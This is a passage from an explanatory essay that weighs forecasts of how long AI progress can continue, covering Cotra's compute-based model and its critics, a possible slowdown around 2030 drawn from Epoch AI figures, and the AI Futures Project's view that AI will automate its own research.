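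The 1.3 came mainly from one study of image recognition, which had six data points. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 model halved every 16 months, a factor of about 1.7 a year. Cotra lowered this because narrow tests with clear scores might exaggerate progress. Later research found that algorithms improve up to ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image model had become an easy task. Similarly, AI prices have fallen fastest for newly reached abilities.

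The distance to cover was roughly 12 orders of magnitude, so the rate made a great difference:

years = ln(10^12) ÷ ln(yearly growth)

This gives 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. The forecaster John Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, which moved its median from 2043 to 2030.

The assumption that progress would level off probably added little to the forecast's error, since the forecast was wrong within six years, long before any ceiling could matter. But a model with a ceiling and too low a rate of progress overestimates by many years how long progress will continue.

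Reviewers disagree about how much of the report is still sound. The Astral Codex Ten review argues that correcting one number nearly fixes it, and that the strange biological guesses mattered little because the high and low ones cancelled out. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that estimating the computation required was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had earlier criticised the model for using fixed values instead of ranges. That criticism is the most useful for anyone making a new forecast. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. It would almost certainly have given them a higher chance if it had allowed for algorithms improving two or three times as fast as it assumed.

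### The case for decades

Many people have assumed that AI will keep improving for decades, though few forecast it outright. The dates Cotra gave in 2020 and the 2054 median from the researchers' survey both imply it.

The best argument for this view is that chips kept improving past every predicted end because engineers kept finding new methods, and that AI has more methods to choose from than chips did. If budgets stopped growing, effective computation would still rise about 4.5-fold a year, because chips deliver 1.49 times as much computation per dollar each year and algorithms become three times as efficient. That is slower than now, but much faster than chips ever improved. Forethought's estimate of how much more efficient algorithms could become would allow about 25 years of threefold annual gains, and longer if progress slowed.

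A long stall after spending levels off would count against this view. Solar prices stopped falling for about four years and then fell again, so a pause of a year or two in AI would prove little. But if chips and algorithms both improved very slowly for five years or more, and no new method took over, the comparison with chips would look poor.

### The case for a slowdown around 2030

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, provides most of the numbers for this view, although it doesn't predict a slowdown itself. It projects that current trends will last until 2030, when the largest models would use about 1,000 times as much training computation as those of 2025. The computers needed to train one of these models would cost about $200 billion, close to 1% of US GDP, and use gigawatts of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* comes closer to predicting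 a slowdown, which it places well under a decade away.

A calculation from Epoch AI's figures shows why 2030 is a natural date for growth in training computation to slow. The computation used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, while the total capacity of AI chips grows 2.3-fold. In 2025 a leading training run used about 2.5% of that capacity. If both trends continued, a single run would need every AI chip in the world sometime between 2030 and 2032. Companies also need chips to serve their customers, so the growth would have to slow before then.

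Better algorithms may not make up for a slowdown in spending. Epoch AI cites some evidence that researchers need growing amounts of computation to discover them. If they do, slower spending would reduce progress in algorithms too, and the 4.5-fold growth used in the argument for decades of improvement is too high.

The report lists three credible reasons why the trends might break before 2030: investors could lose confidence or governments could regulate tightly; chips or energy could run short; or AI could automate much of its own research, which would speed up progress.

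This view would be wrong if training computation were still growing four- or fivefold a year in 2032. It would also be wrong if budgets levelled off as expected and the best models kept improving as fast as before, because that would mean spending had never been the main cause of their improvement.

### The case that AI research automates itself

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called AI 2027 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, all the authors judged that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic.

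On this view, the time AI has left to improve should be measured in years, not decades. AI's estimated room for improvement would last 16 years if prices fell 13-fold a year, but less than two if automated researchers made progress ten times as fast. Chips offer no precedent for this, because computers never took over choosing the direction of chip research.

The group's record counts in its favour. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed AI 2027 predicted, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he scored. It predicted that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But most of the predictions Todd could check are about the years before AI takes over research. Accuracy about those years is only weak evidence for the scenario's boldest claim, which is about what happens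 afterwards.

The view also has the nearest deadline. If companies still depend on people to choose research directions at the end of 2028, the November forecast will have been wrong, though a later date could still be right. The view would be damaged more if AI took over that work and progress stayed at its present rate. That would suggest that computing power or the growing difficulty of the remaining problems sets the pace, and that adding researchers, whether human or AI, cannot change it much.
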